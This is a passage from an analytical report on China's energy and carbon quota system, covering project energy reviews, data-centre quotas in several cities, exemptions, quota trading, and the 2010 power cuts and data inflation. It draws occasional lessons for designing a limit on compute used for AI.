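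2. It sends the report to the review authority. Projects that would use 10,000 tce or more a year go to the province, which decides who reviews smaller ones. A project below both 1,000 tce and 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity needs no separate review.
3. The authority pays an outside body with technical expertise to appraise the report.
4. Officials check that the estimate is sound, that the equipment meets the standards and that the project fits the area's energy targets.
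5. They approve or refuse. Without approval the company may not start building, and if it has already built the plant, it may not run it. An approval lapses if construction has not begun within two years.
6. Before the plant opens, an inspection compares it with what the authority approved. If the plant later uses at least 10% more energy than approved, the company has to apply for a change.

The quota came in at the fourth step. In 2021 the government of Inner Mongolia, a large coal-producing region in the north, circulated draft measures for meeting its energy targets. Officials would have to check where the quota for each new energy-intensive project would come from, and refuse any project without a source. The region would run the quota like a bank account at county, city and regional level. New quota from Beijing would count as income, as would energy freed when factories saved it or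 closed. In an area that had run short of quota, a project could go ahead only if it retired more energy use than it added.

This made the review the point at which a quota could stop a company. A norm allowed a steelmaker to expand, and closing or restricting a working plant would have eliminated jobs and reduced tax revenue. An unbuilt project had no workers yet, and officials could hold it up by not signing. They also had its technical details, which they lacked for most existing firms. The drawback was that new plants, usually the more efficient ones, faced the strictest control, while older competitors kept the energy they already used.

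The Inner Mongolian draft even favoured some firms that had broken the rules. If a company had built a plant without approval but its energy use was already in the region's 2020 baseline, it could resume production after accepting a penalty and completing the paperwork. It needed new quota only if its energy use was going to rise. A firm that had waited for approval had no such claim on the baseline.

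Another weakness is that officials approve a forecast of a project's energy use. If ten projects approved for 100,000 tce each used 9% more, they would use 1.09 Mtce in total and none would have to reapply. A city that had given out its whole quota would then exceed its cap even though every project had followed the rules. The fine for building without approval is at most 100,000 yuan, which is tiny compared with the cost of a steel mill or a large data centre. Companies had more to fear from an order to stop work or close the plant.

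### Cryptocurrency mines in Inner Mongolia

The same draft ordered every cryptocurrency mine in the region to close by the end of April 2021 and banned new ones. These mines are buildings full of computers that compete to earn digital coins by solving puzzles. They use a lot of electricity, employ few people and can move at short notice.

Inner Mongolia had provisionally limited its growth in energy use for 2021 to about 5 Mtce and aimed to cut energy intensity by 3%. Counting electricity at its heat value, a cryptocurrency mine drawing 100 megawatts all year would use about 108,000 tce, or about 2% of that growth. Closing the mine would free this energy for other uses. It would probably also lower the region's energy intensity, since a mine is likely to add much less to GDP per unit of energy than most factories.

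The draft treated mines more harshly than heavy industry. Owners of small ferroalloy furnaces, for example, had until the end of 2022 to close them and could replace them if they retired 1.25 units of capacity for each new unit. Mine owners had a few months at most to close their mines and no right to replace them. The draft also treated mines differently from other computing, since it told officials only to control the construction of data centres "reasonably". The region was therefore rationing computers by what people did with them. This was feasible because mining usually takes place in dedicated buildings on specialised machines. An inspector would find it much harder to tell from the outside whether a general data centre was training an AI model or serving one to customers.

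### How cities rationed energy for data centres

Cities that wanted data centres still had to fit them into their energy quotas. They judged applicants partly by **power usage effectiveness** (PUE), the total electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.3, cooling and other overheads use 0.3 units of electricity for every unit the computing equipment uses.

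Shanghai ran the most formal competition. It wanted to meet necessary demand with the smallest possible total of data centres, a principle that the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization later wrote into its plans. In April 2021 the city offered energy quota for about 30,000 standard racks (server cabinets) at 6 kilowatts each, on terms set out in the commission's *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021). A new centre needed a PUE of 1.3 or lower and normally at least 3,000 racks. Each year it had to produce or support at least 200,000 yuan of revenue and 10,000 yuan of tax per kilowatt.

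In its call for projects, the commission let each company submit one bid per round, for between 18 and 30 megawatts, with written support from the district government. It assessed the bids with outside experts and named ten winners that July, including projects for Alibaba and Tencent. Each was listed at exactly 3,000 racks and 18 megawatts, the smallest size on offer. Either all ten asked for the minimum to improve their chances, or the commission preferred to satisfy ten applicants equally. In 2023 it again listed projects of that size. Like the near-uniform targets for provinces, equal lots are easy to defend, but they don't reflect how much each company needs.

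To guard against hoarding, the commission gave winners four months to apply for the project energy review and prepare the site, six months to start building and two years to open. Winners who missed these deadlines could lose the quota. They could not bid again until the first project was fully running. They also could not change the project's owner or address until it had operated for five years, which made it hard to win a quota and sell it. These rules are among the most useful Chinese precedents for dividing a compute allowance, because an AI company would also have reason to claim capacity early and keep it from rivals.

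The revenue test is harder to defend. An 18-megawatt centre had to show 3.6 billion yuan of revenue a year, but it could count business that it merely "supported". A bank or an online shop might be able to count almost any of its business this way, while a university laboratory would have little to count.

The Beijing municipal government's *北京市数据中心统筹发展实施方案（2021-2023年）* treated research more favourably. New and rebuilt centres had to serve government, major projects and key laboratories first, and the minimum tax per rack did not apply to centres that an organisation ran for its own use. Beijing also divided the city into zones. It banned new data centres in the two central districts, except small "edge" centres that must be close to their users. In the next ring, owners could replace centres that mainly stored data with ones built for AI and other computing. Farther out, the city allowed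 moderate growth, and it encouraged companies to put the rest in neighbouring Hebei and Tianjin.

Beijing planned to close old storage and backup centres gradually if their PUE was above 2.0, if their racks averaged less than 2.5 kilowatts or if less than 30% of their rack space was in use. Owners who rebuilt a centre for cloud computing could not raise the total power of its computing equipment. This rule resembles a capacity swap, except that the limit is in megawatts.

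In Guangdong, the manufacturing city of Dongguan drafted rules that took the energy for data centres directly from other industries. A town that wanted a new centre had to shrink its energy-intensive factories by at least as much energy as the centre would use. Shanghai did the opposite and barred data centres from taking over the quota of factories that had closed. The main terms compare as follows:

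| | Shanghai | Beijing | Dongguan (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest PUE for new centres | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3, then 1.25 after 2022 |
| Minimum tax a year per 6-kilowatt rack | 60,000 yuan | 30,000 to 80,000 yuan, by zone | None listed |
| Priority uses | Finance, trade, shipping, science, AI, smart manufacturing | Government, major projects, key laboratories, finance, telecoms | None listed |
| Use of existing space | New bids wait until the company's earlier project is fully running | Old storage centres less than 30% full to close | Existing halls at least 80% full before expansion |

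Dongguan also asked companies to promise that business from an expanded data centre would appear in the city's own statistics. The centre uses energy where it stands, but its revenue may appear wherever the company has its headquarters. Without such a promise, the city would record the energy use but not the GDP, so its energy intensity would rise.

None of these cities simply wanted less computing. In 2023 Shenzhen, also in Guangdong, planned to reach 500,000 standard racks by 2025 while requiring new centres to keep their PUE below 1.25. These goals are compatible because PUE measures only the building's overheads, so even a centre full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE. An energy quota of 18 megawatts is a poor substitute for a limit on computing, because it allows more computing each time a company installs more efficient chips.

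How much of a quota a data centre uses also depends on how officials convert electricity into coal equivalent. With a PUE of 1.3, an 18-megawatt centre at full load uses about 205 million kilowatt-hours a year. The project energy review counts electricity at its heat value, which gives 25,000 tce. When Shanghai totals the energy use of its large users, it instead uses a figure closer to the fuel a power station burns, which gives 58,000 tce. Shanghai's growth quota for 2017 was 3.21 Mtce, so ten such centres would use 8% of it by the first method and 18% by the second.

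### Data centres under carbon review

Since 1 September 2025, the project energy review has included a carbon assessment, and a company still may not build without passing the review, according to Lexis China's summary, *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). In a draft, the Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission proposed carrying out the energy review and carbon assessment together and including the carbon result in the same approval. Under Shaanxi's October 2025 rules, a project that consists only of buying equipment counts as started when the equipment is on site and installation begins. If other provinces apply this rule to computing, a company may need approval before it fills an existing data hall with new servers, even though it builds nothing.

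Rules on efficiency and location remain. Since 2024, under the national plan for greener data centres, a city whose existing centres are less than half full should not normally plan large new ones. The government wanted the national computing hubs, many of which have plentiful wind and solar power, to take more than 60% of new computing capacity by the end of 2025. Under the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案（2024-2027年）*, owners of centres with a PUE above 1.35 can get up to 1,200 yuan for each tonne of coal equivalent they save, or help with turning the site into an AI computing centre. Shanghai's energy inspections for 2026 cover computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, as well as steelworks and oil refineries.

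The larger change is that for 2026 Shanghai told officials to replace existing users' energy targets with targets for total carbon emissions and carbon intensity (Shanghai Municipal Development and Reform Commission, *关于组织开展2025年度上海市重点单位报送能源利用状况报告…*, 2026). The city had 930 such users in 2025, all above 5,000 tce: five in the "hundred" tier, 11 in the "thousand" and 914 in the "ten thousand". Officials may base a target on an industry standard or on the user's own past emissions. They had until 31 July 2026 to issue the targets, so again more than half the year could pass before a user knew its limit.

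Carbon targets treat data centres very differently than energy targets do. At the rate Shanghai uses for grid electricity, 0.484 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the 18-megawatt centre emits about 99,000 tonnes a year. If its owner buys renewable power from other provinces through the national exchanges, the city counts that electricity as zero-carbon. A centre that bought all its power this way could double in size without adding to its carbon total from electricity. New data centres in the national hubs already have to get 80% of their power from green sources, and officials were discussing how to raise that share, Huanqiu reported. This makes sense for the climate, but it also means that China's targets will limit the amount of computing less as the country moves from energy quotas to carbon quotas.

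## Reserves, exemptions and trading in energy quotas

Under the 2016 caps, each province had a fixed energy limit for 2020. If its economy grew faster than planned, or Beijing gave it a large national project, it had to fit the extra energy use into the same total. In September 2021, as power cuts spread across much of the country, the NDRC published a plan to reform dual control of energy, in which it conceded that control of total energy use lacked flexibility and that too few measures accounted for regional differences.

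The plan, NDRC document 1310 of 2021, kept energy intensity as a binding target and gave provinces several ways to use more energy than their caps allowed. Officials added other ways over the next two and a half years.

### A reserve for national projects

Under the plan, Beijing holds back part of the national total for major national projects and renewable energy. Jiangsu had similarly held back part of its own quota. The NDRC did not give the size of the national reserve or any rules for drawing on it.

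The NDRC can also exempt some or all of a national project's energy use from the province's assessment if the Party leadership and the State Council have approved the project and it starts production during the five-year plan. The NDRC has to weigh the national targets first and report the exemption to the State Council.

A reserve and an exemption both help the province that hosts the project, but an exemption can take the country over its national limit. Suppose the country may increase its energy use by 500 Mtce over five years. If the NDRC holds back 50 and gives the provinces 450, a new national refinery can draw on the 50 and the country stays within its limit. If the NDRC gives the provinces all 500 and exempts the refinery, the country can exceed the limit by whatever the refinery uses. The plan allows both and doesn't require exemptions to come out of the reserve. Similarly, a government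 could stay within its total compute allowance by holding back part of it for a national laboratory, but might exceed the total if it exempted the laboratory instead.

Either way, a governor has good reason to lobby to have a local project classed as national. The reclassification needs approval at the very top, which probably limits how often this works. An exemption also gives the province less reason to care how efficiently the project runs, because the project's energy use no longer affects the province's score.

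### A higher intensity target with a reward

The NDRC gave each province a basic target for cutting energy intensity and a higher "incentive" target. A province that misses the basic target faces public criticism and a deadline for correcting the problem. If a province reaches the incentive target, the NDRC doesn't assess its total energy use for that five-year plan.

An imaginary province used 100 Mtce of energy in 2020 and has a cap of 115 Mtce for 2025. Its basic target for cutting energy intensity is 13.5%, and its incentive target is 15%. Its GDP grows by 40% over the five years. If it cuts intensity by 15%, it uses 119 Mtce, which is 4 Mtce over the cap, but it faces no penalty because it met the incentive target. If it cuts intensity by 14.5%, it uses 119.7 Mtce and fails its assessment on total energy use. The last 0.7 Mtce of savings therefore matters far more to the governor than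 the savings before it.

This is a strong incentive both to save energy and to cheat. The province that stopped at 14.5% could reach 15% on paper by overstating its GDP by 0.6%, which would be much easier than saving another 0.7 Mtce.

The NDRC also gave energy intensity more weight in provinces' scores and treated a province that was on schedule for its five-year targets as having met its annual ones. According to *China refines dual-control scheme* (2022) by S&P Global Commodity Insights, an energy and commodities data company, the government would assess the national intensity target only at the end of the five years, whereas in 2021 it had checked progress every quarter. This gave provinces less reason to shut factories each December to meet a deadline. It also let governors leave the hardest savings until near the end of the plan, when they might no longer be in office.

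### Efficient provinces and lagging ones

In dividing total energy use, the NDRC promised to favour provinces that used energy efficiently and grew quickly. It made GDP per unit of energy an important basis for the targets and listed nine other factors, again without weights.

This partly answers the local officials who complained of "whipping the fast ox", because an efficient province can now expect a larger energy quota. But a province can also score well on GDP per unit of energy by having little heavy industry. A smelter that moves from Ningxia to Guangdong uses about as much energy as before.

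Provinces that have fallen behind on their basic intensity target must delay or limit approvals for energy-intensive projects, and must offset any new one by cutting at least as much energy use elsewhere. To offset a smelter that will use 200,000 tce a year, the province must eliminate at least 200,000 tce of existing annual use. The Inner Mongolian draft had already proposed this kind of offset for areas short of quota.

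The steel rules count capacity, but this rule counts energy, so closing a furnace that has stood idle for years should earn nothing. That works only if officials know how much energy the old plant used, which its owner has an incentive to overstate. The rule also makes wasteful plants valuable, because an old plant that uses more energy can make room for a larger new project.

### How the cap came to follow the intensity target

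On 28 December 2021 the State Council changed how provinces set their caps. Under its document 33 of 2021, each province calculates a yearly cap from its own GDP growth target and its basic intensity target. If its economy grows faster than expected, it may raise the cap.

In the notation used earlier for the 2016 targets, the new cap is

E × (1 − c) × G

where G is now the growth that the province plans. This is just the intensity target expressed as a quantity of energy. If growth beats the plan and the province raises its cap to match, the cap again equals what the intensity target allows. If growth falls short, the cap is looser than the intensity target. In both cases, a province that meets its basic intensity target also stays within its cap.

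Under the 2016 system, Jiangsu would have had to cut energy intensity by 24% if its economy grew by 8% a year. With a cap calculated in the new way, the 17% cut required by its intensity target would have been enough.

The changes were a substantial relaxation for fast-growing provinces, although S&P Global Commodity Insights called them modest and noted that the State Council had set no national cap in advance. The State Council said only that provinces could adjust their totals "as appropriate", so Beijing might still refuse a large increase. Officials within provinces also kept asking new projects to show where their energy quota would come from.

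### Energy that no longer counts

The government also stopped counting some kinds of energy. Apart from the exemption for national projects, the main changes were:

| Date | Document | No longer counted in the total | No longer counted in energy intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | NDRC document 1310 | Some renewable power, in provinces that used an unusually large share of it | Nothing |
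| December 2021 | State Council document 33 | Growth in renewable power since 2020; fuel used as raw material | Fuel used as raw material |
| January 2024 | NDRC document 113 | All non-fossil energy | All non-fossil energy |

The September 2021 exemption was narrow. Beijing gives each province a minimum share of electricity that must come from renewable sources and a higher incentive share. If these were 20% and 22%, a province that reached 21.9% would get no exemption, while one that reached 22.1% would not have to count its renewable electricity above 20% against its energy quota.

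China's leaders soon adopted a broader exemption. According to an official explanation of the renewables rules, the Central Economic Work Conference, their annual meeting on economic policy, decided on 10 December 2021 to exempt all new renewable energy and fuel used as raw material. A notice dated 15 August 2022 set out how to measure the renewable part, and the government made the exemption public that November, as Zheng (2022) reported in *Clean power use gains support*. Officials deduct any growth in a province's renewable power use since 2020 from its energy total. They still count that growth when they calculate energy intensity, so wasting wind power worsens a province's score.

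As proof, the province uses green certificates, which the state issues to renewable generators for the power they produce. A province gets credit for the certificates its electricity users hold, and certificates are generally transferable. If electricity is counted at its heat value, a province 1 Mtce over its cap could cover the excess with additional certificates for about 8.1 billion kilowatt-hours, without any change at its factories.

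**Feedstock** is fuel that a factory turns into a product instead of burning it, such as oil made into plastics or coal made into ammonia. It accounted for as much as 22% of China's petroleum use in 2020, according to Mysteel, a commodities data company. S&P Global Commodity Insights says China exempted feedstock to protect the supply of chemicals and to prepare for carbon targets, which would not count carbon that ends up in a product.

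Under Shanxi province's rules of January 2023, officials deduct feedstock from energy use in both the base year and the target year but leave GDP unchanged. The rules also cover energy reviews of individual projects. If a chemical plant would use 400,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, 250,000 of it as feedstock, officials use the full 400,000 to decide which level of government reviews the plant, but count mainly the other 150,000 when they assess its effect on local energy targets.

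Feedstock can be hard to tell from fuel. In October 2022 a copper smelter asked the National Bureau of Statistics about the coal dust it added to molten copper to remove oxygen. The bureau replied that the company could report coal used this way as raw material, but not coal it burned for heat or power. A company that uses coal for both purposes has to report each amount separately, and its local government gains if the company overstates the raw material share. Shanxi told officials to watch for this and threatened companies that falsified their figures. According to Climate Cooperation China, a website on Chinese climate policy, the NDRC also kept feedstock in its efficiency standards and project reviews so that the exemption would not encourage waste.

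The largest exemption came in 2024, when a notice took non-fossil energy out of the intensity target as well as the total. Enviliance's *China announces promotion of non-fossil energy through green power certificates* dates the notice to 27 January, and China Policy's *green electricity certificates to help energy intensity target* gives 2 February as its release date. Mysteel noted that the exemption helped provinces that were behind on their intensity targets, because they could now improve their results by buying green power or certificates.

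The change mattered more than the earlier exemption from the total because, since document 33, a province that met its intensity target had little trouble with its cap. Provinces therefore needed help with the intensity target.

An imaginary province shows how much the exemptions can do. It burns the same amount of fossil fuel in 2025 as in 2020 but uses more feedstock and renewable power:

| Energy use (Mtce) | 2020 | 2025 |
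|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel burned | 80 | 80 |
| Feedstock | 10 | 18 |
| Renewable power | 10 | 22 |
| **All energy** | **100** | **120** |
| Counted in the total under the 2021 exemptions | 90 | 90 |
| Counted in energy intensity under the 2021 exemptions | 90 | 102 |
| Counted in both under the 2024 exemption | 80 | 80 |

The province uses 20% more energy, but its official total stays flat. If its GDP has grown by 25%, its energy intensity has fallen by 4% if all energy is counted, by 9% under the 2021 exemptions, and by 20% under the 2024 exemption, assuming that officials deduct non-fossil energy from both years. The national target for the period was a 13.5% reduction, so the province would meet it only under the 2024 exemption.

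This makes sense as climate policy because the province can use more wind and solar power without burning more fossil fuel, but the cap no longer limits energy use. An exemption is safe if the exempt activity doesn't cause the problem the cap is meant to limit. If a compute allowance was meant to limit training, exempting chips used to run finished AI models would be unsafe, because a company can often move the same chips to training.

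Local officials passed the exemptions on to individual projects. Under Inner Mongolia's 2024 measures, an energy-intensive project needs quota for only part of its energy use if it runs mainly on electricity, accepts an obligation to get 50% of that electricity from renewable sources, and meets the energy intensity requirements. The region also planned to make all its existing energy-intensive companies use a set share of renewable power by 2025.

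### Selling quota between provinces

The 2021 reform plan also let provinces trade parts of their caps:

- The seller has to be making good progress on energy intensity and have more room under its cap than it needs.
- The buyer has to be short of room and want to build projects that fit national industrial, energy-saving and environmental policy. It also has to be sure of meeting its basic intensity target.
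- After the sale, Beijing changes both provinces' caps and assesses them against the new figures.

If a province with a cap of 100 Mtce sells 6 Mtce to one with a cap of 200, their caps become 94 and 206. The combined limit is still 300, and the energy goes to the province that values it more. The condition on buyers stops a province from buying quota instead of meeting its intensity target, but it also excludes the provinces with the worst shortages.

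The reward for reaching the incentive target can allow combined energy use to exceed the combined caps. If the seller reaches its incentive target after the trade, nobody assesses its total energy use. It can then go back to using 100 Mtce while the buyer uses 206, for a combined 306. The reform plan does not prevent this, though Beijing could have done so by making sellers keep to their reduced caps whatever they achieved on intensity.

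Weak demand was a bigger problem. Only provinces that could meet their basic intensity target were allowed to buy, and three months later document 33 let those provinces raise their caps to whatever that target allowed. An eligible buyer would then have no shortage to cover, unless Beijing refused to let it raise its cap. Certificates also gave provinces a cheaper or at least simpler way to deal with a tight cap, because a company could buy them without two governors having to agree on a sale.

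A province with spare quota also had reasons to be cautious about selling it. If it sold quota and then attracted a large factory, it might need the quota back, and the plan set neither a price nor a way to reverse the sale. Most governors would probably have kept their spare quota in case they needed it later.

### Energy-use rights for companies

China had already tried trading among companies. In September 2016 the NDRC chose four provinces, Zhejiang, Fujian, Henan and Sichuan, to test "energy-use rights", each allowing a company to use one tonne of coal equivalent. The NDRC planned to start trading in 2017 and evaluate the pilot in 2020, after which the government would consider extending it.

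Each province divided its energy cap among cities, then gave companies rights to use energy under the cap. For industries with too much capacity or high energy use, officials could calculate a company's rights by multiplying its recent output by the energy use per tonne of the industry's most efficient producers, and adjusting for planned capacity cuts. If the benchmark for cement clinker were 95 kilograms of coal equivalent per tonne, a plant making 2 million tonnes would get about 190,000 rights, each covering one tonne of coal equivalent. If it used 105 kilograms per tonne, it would be 20,000 rights short. Other companies could get rights equal to their average energy use over recent years, so those that had already saved energy received fewer.

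Companies got most of their rights free and paid only for energy above their quota. A company that used less than its quota could sell the difference without losing rights the following year. Any rights left over at the annual settlement expired. The companies reported their own energy use, outside auditors checked the reports, and officials made spot checks.

Each province set an opening price and was supposed to move gradually to prices set by bidding. Reliable totals for the amounts traded and the prices paid are scarce, so the evidence that trade stayed thin is indirect. In December 2021, a year after the planned evaluation, the State Council was still telling officials to deepen the pilots. Huang Yu, a securities analyst, wrote in April 2022 that the pilots were still exploratory, although Jiangxi and Hebei had started similar schemes.

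In *The Effect of Energy Use Rights Trading Policy on Environmental Performance* (2023), Le, Ren and Li blame companies that bought and stored far more rights than they needed, and local governments that interfered too much. The hoarding is a little puzzling, because unused rights expired each year under the national plan. Either some provinces had looser rules, or companies hoarded rights only within each year.

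The explanation about local governments is more convincing, because cities had energy caps of their own. When a company sells rights to a company in another city, one of the two city governments has reason to object, even if the sale suits both companies. If the province leaves the caps alone, the buyer's extra energy use counts against its city's cap. If the province moves part of the cap from the seller's city to the buyer's, the seller's city has less room to grow.

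The rules also gave companies a weak reason to buy. The NDRC threatened to name and blacklist those that refused to comply, but it set no fine per missing right, so a company could not easily compare the price of buying rights with the penalty for falling short. Power plants had to hold both energy-use rights and carbon allowances for the same coal. Wurigenhexige, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to manage this overlap with a model of how such plants should trade.

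Le and colleagues compared 262 cities from 2005 to 2019 and found that, after 2016, industrial pollution per unit of output fell more in the four pilot provinces than elsewhere. The result held up in several statistical checks, but the study measured pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and dust, not energy saved or rights traded. Pollution could have fallen this way even if companies hardly traded, because the pilots also brought quotas, audits and closer monitoring of energy use.

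## Enforcing the energy targets, and their replacement by carbon targets

Every year the NDRC graded the provinces on their energy targets and published the grades. For 2017 it placed 12 provinces in the top grade, "exceeded", and 16 in the next, "met". Liaoning, Ningxia and Xinjiang failed, according to the NDRC's *Assessment results of 2017 provincial “double control” targets* (2018). The bulletin listed each province's targets and grade but not its energy use, so outsiders couldn't tell which target the three provinces had missed or by how much.

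The NDRC issued these grades on 27 November 2018, almost eleven months after the year they covered. The yearly targets were also a little loose. The provinces' 2017 quotas for growth in energy use add up to about 156 Mtce, compared with 136 Mtce for one-fifth of their five-year quotas. Growth of 156 Mtce every year would have exceeded the five-year total by almost 100 Mtce.

Even so, three failures in one year was strict by earlier standards. The NDRC's *12th FYP period Energy-saving target and results by province* (2016), which covers 2011–2015, lists ten provinces as having exceeded their targets, 20 as having met them and Xinjiang as having "basically" met its target. No province failed, partly because the national target was easy to reach. The country cut energy intensity by 18.4%, against a target of 16%. But the word "basically" suggests that Xinjiang fell a little short of its target,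 which was one of the lowest in the country, and that the NDRC chose not to call that a failure.

A bad grade was supposed to damage officials' careers, and some evidence suggests that energy results did affect promotion, though probably less than economic growth did. In *Have China's provinces achieved their targets of energy intensity reduction?*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues cite research by Zheng and others which found that cutting energy intensity improved an official's chances of promotion. MERICS's *Climate goals for officials + Textile sector + Alcohol industry* cites a 2025 review of more than 60 studies, in which economic performance had the strongest link with promotion and environmental performance had a secondary one.

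### The power cuts of 2010

By the end of 2009 China had cut energy intensity by 15.6% from its 2005 level, according to revised official figures in Lelyveld's *China Cuts to Save Energy* (2010). To reach the 20% target, it needed to cut intensity by about another 5% in 2010. Instead, intensity rose by 3.2% in the first quarter, because the government had responded to the global financial crisis with a building programme that used huge amounts of steel and cement. The State Council ordered the provinces to catch up by December.

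Local officials could not refit a steel industry in a few months, so they turned off the power. In Anhui they cut power to 506 factories in eight cities for a month, according to AFP's *China province cuts power to 500 plants* (2010). Officials in parts of Hebei had achieved a cut of 0.9% by mid-year against a full-year target of 6.6%, and The Diplomat's *Saving Energy, China Style* (2010) reports that they responded with long blackouts. The steel city of Tangshan, also in Hebei, set a production limit for each of 30 plants and threatened to cut off power and water to any that exceeded it. China Daily's *Power cuts call for energy efficiency* (2010) put the average reduction there at 4%.

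Anping, a county in Hebei, went furthest. As Watts described in *Chinese County Resorts to Blackouts in Pursuit of Energy Efficiency* (2010), it cut electricity to homes, factories and public buildings for 22 hours in every three days. At least two hospitals and a set of traffic lights lost power.

The design of the target helps explain these cuts. Suppose a province's steelworks use 40% of its energy and produce 10% of its GDP. Closing them for two months reduces the province's yearly energy use by 6.7% and its GDP by only 1.7%, so energy intensity falls by about 5%. Cutting power to homes is an even better way to lower intensity on paper, because homes use energy and add almost nothing to GDP. The target therefore gave Anping a reason to black out homes as well as factories.

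The energy savings were partly illusory. A manager quoted in *China Blackouts Factories, Villages To Meet Energy Targets* bought a generator to keep his wire factory in Anping running, and it may well have been dirtier than the grid. A local woman told Watts that her shop was selling plenty of diesel generators.

The central government criticised Anping, which ended the blackouts and apologised. Xie Zhenhua of the NDRC said that six or seven provinces had done wrong. Beijing ordered a halt to arbitrary power cuts but did not relax the deadline. That September Wen Jiabao, the prime minister, said that China would reach its goal even if that reduced GDP growth. A county head who heard both messages could reasonably conclude that only the cuts to hospitals had been a mistake.

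In response, the government set a lower national target of 16% for the next plan, which Jia, in *China releases more realistic energy saving and carbon emission reductions*, welcomed as more realistic. It also put more weight on yearly targets so that savings would not pile up at the end. Some companies then failed their yearly targets because they were planning one large upgrade for later in the period. The 2021 reform loosened the yearly targets again. Frequent deadlines discourage the rush that a single distant deadline invites, but they penalise big investments that take time.

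### Results that landed exactly on target

The official results for 2006–2010 look too neat. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' table, all 30 provinces that the NDRC assessed met their targets. Twenty-three did so by less than half a percentage point, and ten of those by less than a tenth of a point. Liaoning and Zhejiang, which both had to cut by 20%, reported cuts of 20.01%.

Officials who had shut factories down could let them restart once they were sure of meeting the target, which would explain some of this bunching. But it is hard to hit a target to within a hundredth of a point by timing power cuts, because nobody knows a province's GDP that precisely until well after the year has ended. At least some of the provinces probably adjusted their figures.

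Zhang and colleagues checked the GDP figures against satellite images of lights at night, which local officials can't easily alter. They calculated a new growth rate for each province, giving the official rate a weight of 85% and a rate estimated from the lights 15%. With the new rates, energy intensity still fell in every province, but about half the provinces missed their targets by two percentage points or more. The gap was largest in Tianjin, where the official cut of 21% shrank to 13%.

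That last figure makes Tianjin's result look worse than it was, because the study subtracts GDP growth from energy growth to get the change in intensity, which is accurate only for small changes. Dividing one by the other gives Tianjin a cut of about 16%, which is still a clear miss. The 85% weight is also a rough judgment about the quality of China's statistics in general, so the exact number of failures is not very reliable. Stronger evidence of falsification came in 2017 and 2018, when Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Tianjin admitted that they had inflated past economic data. As Zhang and colleagues point out, overstating GDP helped provinces in two ways, by raising reported growth and lowering reported energy intensity.

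Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, nevertheless found the official claim about 2006–2010 "largely plausible". They were discussing the national figures, which the national statistics bureau compiles separately, so their assessment could be right even if many provinces exaggerated. Such exaggeration would also help explain how the country fell slightly short of its target when no province had.

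Companies' reports show a similar pattern. *Herding Cats* (Karplus, Shen and Zhang, 2020) examined the first scheme for large energy users, which ran from 2006 to 2010. A company's saving in a year was its output multiplied by the fall in energy used per unit of output. For example, a mill that made 5 million tonnes of steel and cut its energy use from 560 to 550 kilograms of coal equivalent per tonne would save 50,000 tonnes of coal equivalent. A suspiciously large number of companies reported savings of between 100% and 102.5% of their target. Output and efficiency are both hard to predict, so the results should have been more spread out. In 2010 only 15 of the 881 companies that officials evaluated failed, and no independent auditor had checked the savings.

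In the next plan the government expanded the scheme to about 16,000 users and monitored them more closely. Reported failures rose to 9.5% in 2012 and were still 7.1% in 2014. Newcomers' inexperience can't explain all of this rise, because 8.7% of 412 companies that had been in the first scheme also failed in 2012. Karplus and colleagues found no sign of manipulation this time and think that companies had begun to report more honestly. That is plausible, but their second test was weaker because the NDRC had published savings only for companies that failed, so they could look only for a gap just below the target. If every company under a compute allowance reported using just less than its limit, the regulator would have good reason to inspect their data centres.

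Some users did not cooperate, which was the reason provinces gave most often for a failure. The Central Party School, which trains senior officials and outranks the NDRC, did not submit complete paperwork for 2012, and the NDRC could do little more than publish that fact.

### The shortfall of 2016–2020

By official figures, China cut energy intensity by 13.2% in these years, short of its 15% target. Yet Li and colleagues, using a separate set of energy data, estimate that 22 of 30 provinces met their own targets. Both can be true because some of the provinces that missed their targets use a lot of energy. Li and colleagues estimate that energy intensity rose in Shanxi and Inner Mongolia, two of the main coal regions.

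Li and colleagues also set their estimates of carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP, beside what provincial governments reported:

| Province | Target cut in carbon intensity, 2015–2020 | Official result | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebei | 20.5% | More than 25% | 6% |
| Heilongjiang | 18% | 20.5% | 11% |
| Guangdong | 20.5% | 22.4% | 14% |
| Gansu | 17% | 28% | 18% |
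| Sichuan | 19.5% | 29.9% | 42% |
| Chongqing | 19.5% | 21.9% | 46% |

Hebei, Heilongjiang and Guangdong met their targets on the official figures but missed them on the independent ones. Inflated reporting probably doesn't explain all the gaps, because Sichuan and Chongqing did much better on the independent figures, and officials have no obvious reason to understate a success by 24 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to data sources and accounting methods. The gaps are so large that setting a target of 18% instead of 20.5% hardly matters without agreement on how to measure the result.

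Central inspectors found a simpler reason for the national shortfall, which was that some provinces had not tried very hard. Beijing sends teams of environmental inspectors to check on provincial governments, and they criticised eight provinces for developing energy-intensive projects. Dialogue Earth's *Provinces criticised for missing energy intensity targets* summarises what they found:

- In Shanxi, 71 of the 101 energy-intensive projects under construction had no approval.
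- Shanxi had also relaxed its limit on coal's share of energy use from 73% to 80%, and was on course to miss even that.
- Officials in Liaoning had waived penalties for projects that started without approval.
- The Guangxi government had only told off its cities for missing their energy targets, when it should have held officials to account.
- Some local governments had cut electricity prices for polluting industries that Beijing wanted to charge more.

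In Shanxi, the project energy review could not keep new plants within the quota because most companies started building before it took place. To enforce the quota once inspectors arrived, the province would have had to stop projects that already had money and jobs in them.

### The barometer of August 2021

To catch problems earlier, the NDRC also issued quick progress reports during the year, which it called a barometer. The one for the first half of 2021 gave each province an alert level for energy intensity and another for total energy use. In the nine provinces at level 1 for intensity, the most serious, intensity had risen when it was supposed to fall. Those at level 2 had cut it, but too slowly. The NDRC's *Barometer of the achievement of dual control targets for energy consumption* (2021) covered every province except Tibet:

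| Alert for energy intensity | Alert for total energy use | Provinces |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 | Qinghai, Ningxia, Guangxi, Guangdong, Fujian, Yunnan, Jiangsu |
| Level 1 | Level 2 | Xinjiang, Shaanxi |
| Level 2 | Level 2 | Zhejiang, Sichuan, Anhui |
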